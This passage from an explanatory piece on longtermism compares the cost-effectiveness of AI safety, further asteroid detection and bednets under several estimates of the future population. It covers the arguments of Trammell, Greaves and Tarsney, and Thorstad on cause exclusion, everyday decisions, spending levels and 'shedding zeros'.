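
| Estimate of future lives | Further asteroid detection | AI safety | If donors exclude AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main (10²⁴) | 11 million times | 40 trillion times | Trammell's argument still works |
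| Low (10¹⁸) | 11 times | 40 million times | Trammell's argument still works |
| Restricted (10¹⁴) | 1/900 | 4,000 times | Asteroids no longer support it |

On the restricted estimate of the future's size, AI safety is the only one of Greaves and MacAskill's three main examples that beats bednets. A donor who expects a future of that size and excludes AI safety is left with none of the three to show that a longtermist cause can beat bednets. So Trammell is right that excluding causes needn't narrow the scope of longtermism, but only if the future is large enough for one of the remaining causes to qualify.

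### Minimal and expansive longtermism

A donor who excludes most causes may leave the scope of longtermism unchanged but still lose much of what longtermists care about. Greaves and Tarsney distinguish two versions of longtermism. Minimal longtermism is the view that it is extremely important for the far future that philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers direct significantly more resources towards reducing existential risks from technology. Expansive longtermism is the view that there are many other ways to improve the far future, that they determine which option is best in nearly every decision, and that this will stay true for decades even if the world spends vastly more on them.

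The table compares both versions with a view on which asteroid detection is the only longtermist cause worth funding.

| | Minimal longtermism | Expansive longtermism | Asteroid detection only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | Perhaps only direct work on risks from technology | Many very different projects | One |
| Decisions | Unrestricted giving and public budgets, some careers and some regulation | Nearly all decisions by nearly everyone | Unrestricted giving and public budgets, until the search is fully funded |
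| Resources | Perhaps less than 2% of world GDP | Perhaps more than 50% of world GDP | At most about $1.2 billion in total |

On the asteroid-only view, work on risks from technology does not deserve more money, which contradicts even minimal longtermism. If Trammell's conclusion is true, almost everything longtermists recommend could still be a mistake.

Greaves and Tarsney think a short list of interventions would also make "longtermism" an unhelpful label. If only work on risks from technology does much for the far future, it would be more informative to say that this work matters most. Grouping it with other projects under one name might make attempts to shape the far future seem credible when they have no real chance of working. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks only asteroid detection qualifies would do better to talk about planetary defence.

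#### Everyday decisions

Even a choice of breakfast can affect how much money goes to longtermist causes. Greaves and Tarsney imagine someone who gives half of what is left in her bank account each month to an organisation that works to prevent engineered pandemics. Her donation then depends on everything she buys and anything that affects her pay. Most people don't give this way, but their choices may still have very small effects on such funding through the wider economy.

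Whether those effects matter depends on how good the best longtermist cause is. Suppose that eating a cheaper breakfast gives that cause an extra millionth of a dollar on average. The table shows how large a donation to bednets would do as much good as that millionth of a dollar.

| Estimate of future lives | If the money goes to further asteroid detection | If it goes to AI safety |
|---|---|---|
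| Main | $11 | $40 million |
| Low | 0.001 cents | $40 |
| Restricted | Less than a millionth of a cent | 0.4 cents |

On the main estimate for AI safety, choosing the cheaper breakfast would do as much good as saving 10,000 lives, so nobody could justify buying the nicer one. On the low estimate for asteroid detection, the taste of the food could easily matter more. Thorstad makes the same point in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. If reducing existential risk is ten or twenty orders of magnitude better than anything else, it may determine even which cereal to buy, but if it is only a few orders better, it probably doesn't.

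Greaves and Tarsney also consider what they call the many levers argument. The far future may depend slightly on economic growth, population size, education, norms of tolerance and the relative power of different countries. Nearly everything we do affects at least one of these. A nutritious breakfast might make someone more productive at work, which would slightly raise economic growth. Greaves and Tarsney find the argument suggestive but inconclusive, because nobody knows how much weaker these indirect effects are than the effects of direct spending. Thorstad replies that rapid diminution and washing out apply to the levers too.

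Excluding AI safety therefore has its largest effect on these everyday decisions. Longtermism applies to a donor with a free choice if just one longtermist option is moderately better than bednets. For it to affect what someone should eat for breakfast, some cause must be so valuable that even the tiny effect of that choice on it matters.

#### How much money

Greaves and Tarsney use a simple model to estimate how much the world should spend on existential risk. In the model, each doubling of spending does the same amount of good, so an extra dollar is worth half as much once spending has doubled. They assume that the world now spends about $1 billion a year on existential risk, or 0.001% of its GDP, and that the only other use for its money is present consumption. People in extreme poverty live on about $500 a year, and giving everyone in the world that amount would cost about 4% of world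 GDP.

If an extra dollar for existential risk does R times as much good as an extra dollar for someone in extreme poverty, the best ratio of spending on existential risk to spending on consumption is

R × 0.001%/4% = R/4,000

When R is 10, the world should spend about 0.25% of GDP on existential risk in the model. When R is 10,000, the share rises to 71%, leaving each person about $3,600 a year to live on. Greaves and Tarsney say that some longtermists think the true value of R is 10 or less while others think it is 10,000 or more, so the model doesn't determine how much to spend.

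The model doesn't suit asteroid detection, because a search ends once there is nothing left to find. Finishing the search would cost $1.2 billion, less than 0.002% of one year's world GDP. An asteroid-only longtermism would therefore cost very little and avoid a common worry that longtermism demands too much of people alive today.

Greaves and Tarsney illustrate that worry with a bleak scenario in which most people work to prevent extinction and live on rice and beans, with little money for health care and none for art or games. They think a milder scenario is somewhat more likely, in which good opportunities for direct work on existential risk soon run out. The best remaining ways to reduce the risk would then be better government, education and prosperity, which people already want. They also think people would burn out or rebel long before the bleak scenario became stable. Even if that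 scenario were best overall, no one would necessarily have a duty to bring it about.

### Removing zeros

In the interview with Pierson and Gibert, Thorstad describes a broader strategy for shrinking longtermism, which he calls "shedding zeros". Longtermists often say that their best projects are 10 or 15 orders of magnitude better than the alternatives, and each of Thorstad's objections removes some of that advantage. He says that whenever he presents one, someone in the audience replies that they could accept it and still be a longtermist. He thinks they may be right about each objection alone, but doubts that they could accept all of them and still be longtermists.

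For example, someone might put the chance that populations will grow as large as longtermists assume at 1 in 100 million, and the chance that existential risk will soon fall to a very low level at 1 in a billion. On the main estimate, AI safety is 40 trillion times as good as bednets. Multiplying by the first probability alone leaves it 400,000 times as good, and multiplying by the second alone leaves it 40,000 times as good. Multiplying by both makes it only 1/2,500 as good. Further asteroid detection starts with a much smaller advantage, and either probability alone would put it behind bednets.

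Multiplying the two reductions assumes they are independent, and they may not be. If a friendly superintelligent AI would bring both lasting safety and enormous populations, the two largely depend on the same event, and longtermists should reduce their estimate by about nine orders of magnitude instead of 17.

The two reductions also can't both apply in full. Taking 17 zeros from the main estimate leaves only ten million expected future lives, far fewer than are alive today. Even the pessimistic population projection that Thorstad cites allows for about 30 billion more births. If the future held only 30 billion lives, AI safety would save 0.03 lives per $100 on Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, still slightly more than bednets. Doubts about the size of the future can therefore remove nearly all of AI safety's advantage, but to remove the rest, Thorstad also needs doubts about the risk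 or about how far spending can reduce it.

Mathers also points out that Thorstad has looked hard for mistakes that make the future seem too large, but probably much less hard for mistakes that make it seem too small. One commenter in the thread suggested two reasons it could be larger. Natural selection should eventually favour people who want more children, so low birth rates may not last. And some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds, while no group is clearly determined to stop them. Greaves and MacAskill also think that any reasonable estimate must be substantially higher than 10²⁴. If the estimate were higher, longtermists could accept larger cuts to it and still make their case, but it would also depend more on futures that nobody knows how to forecast.
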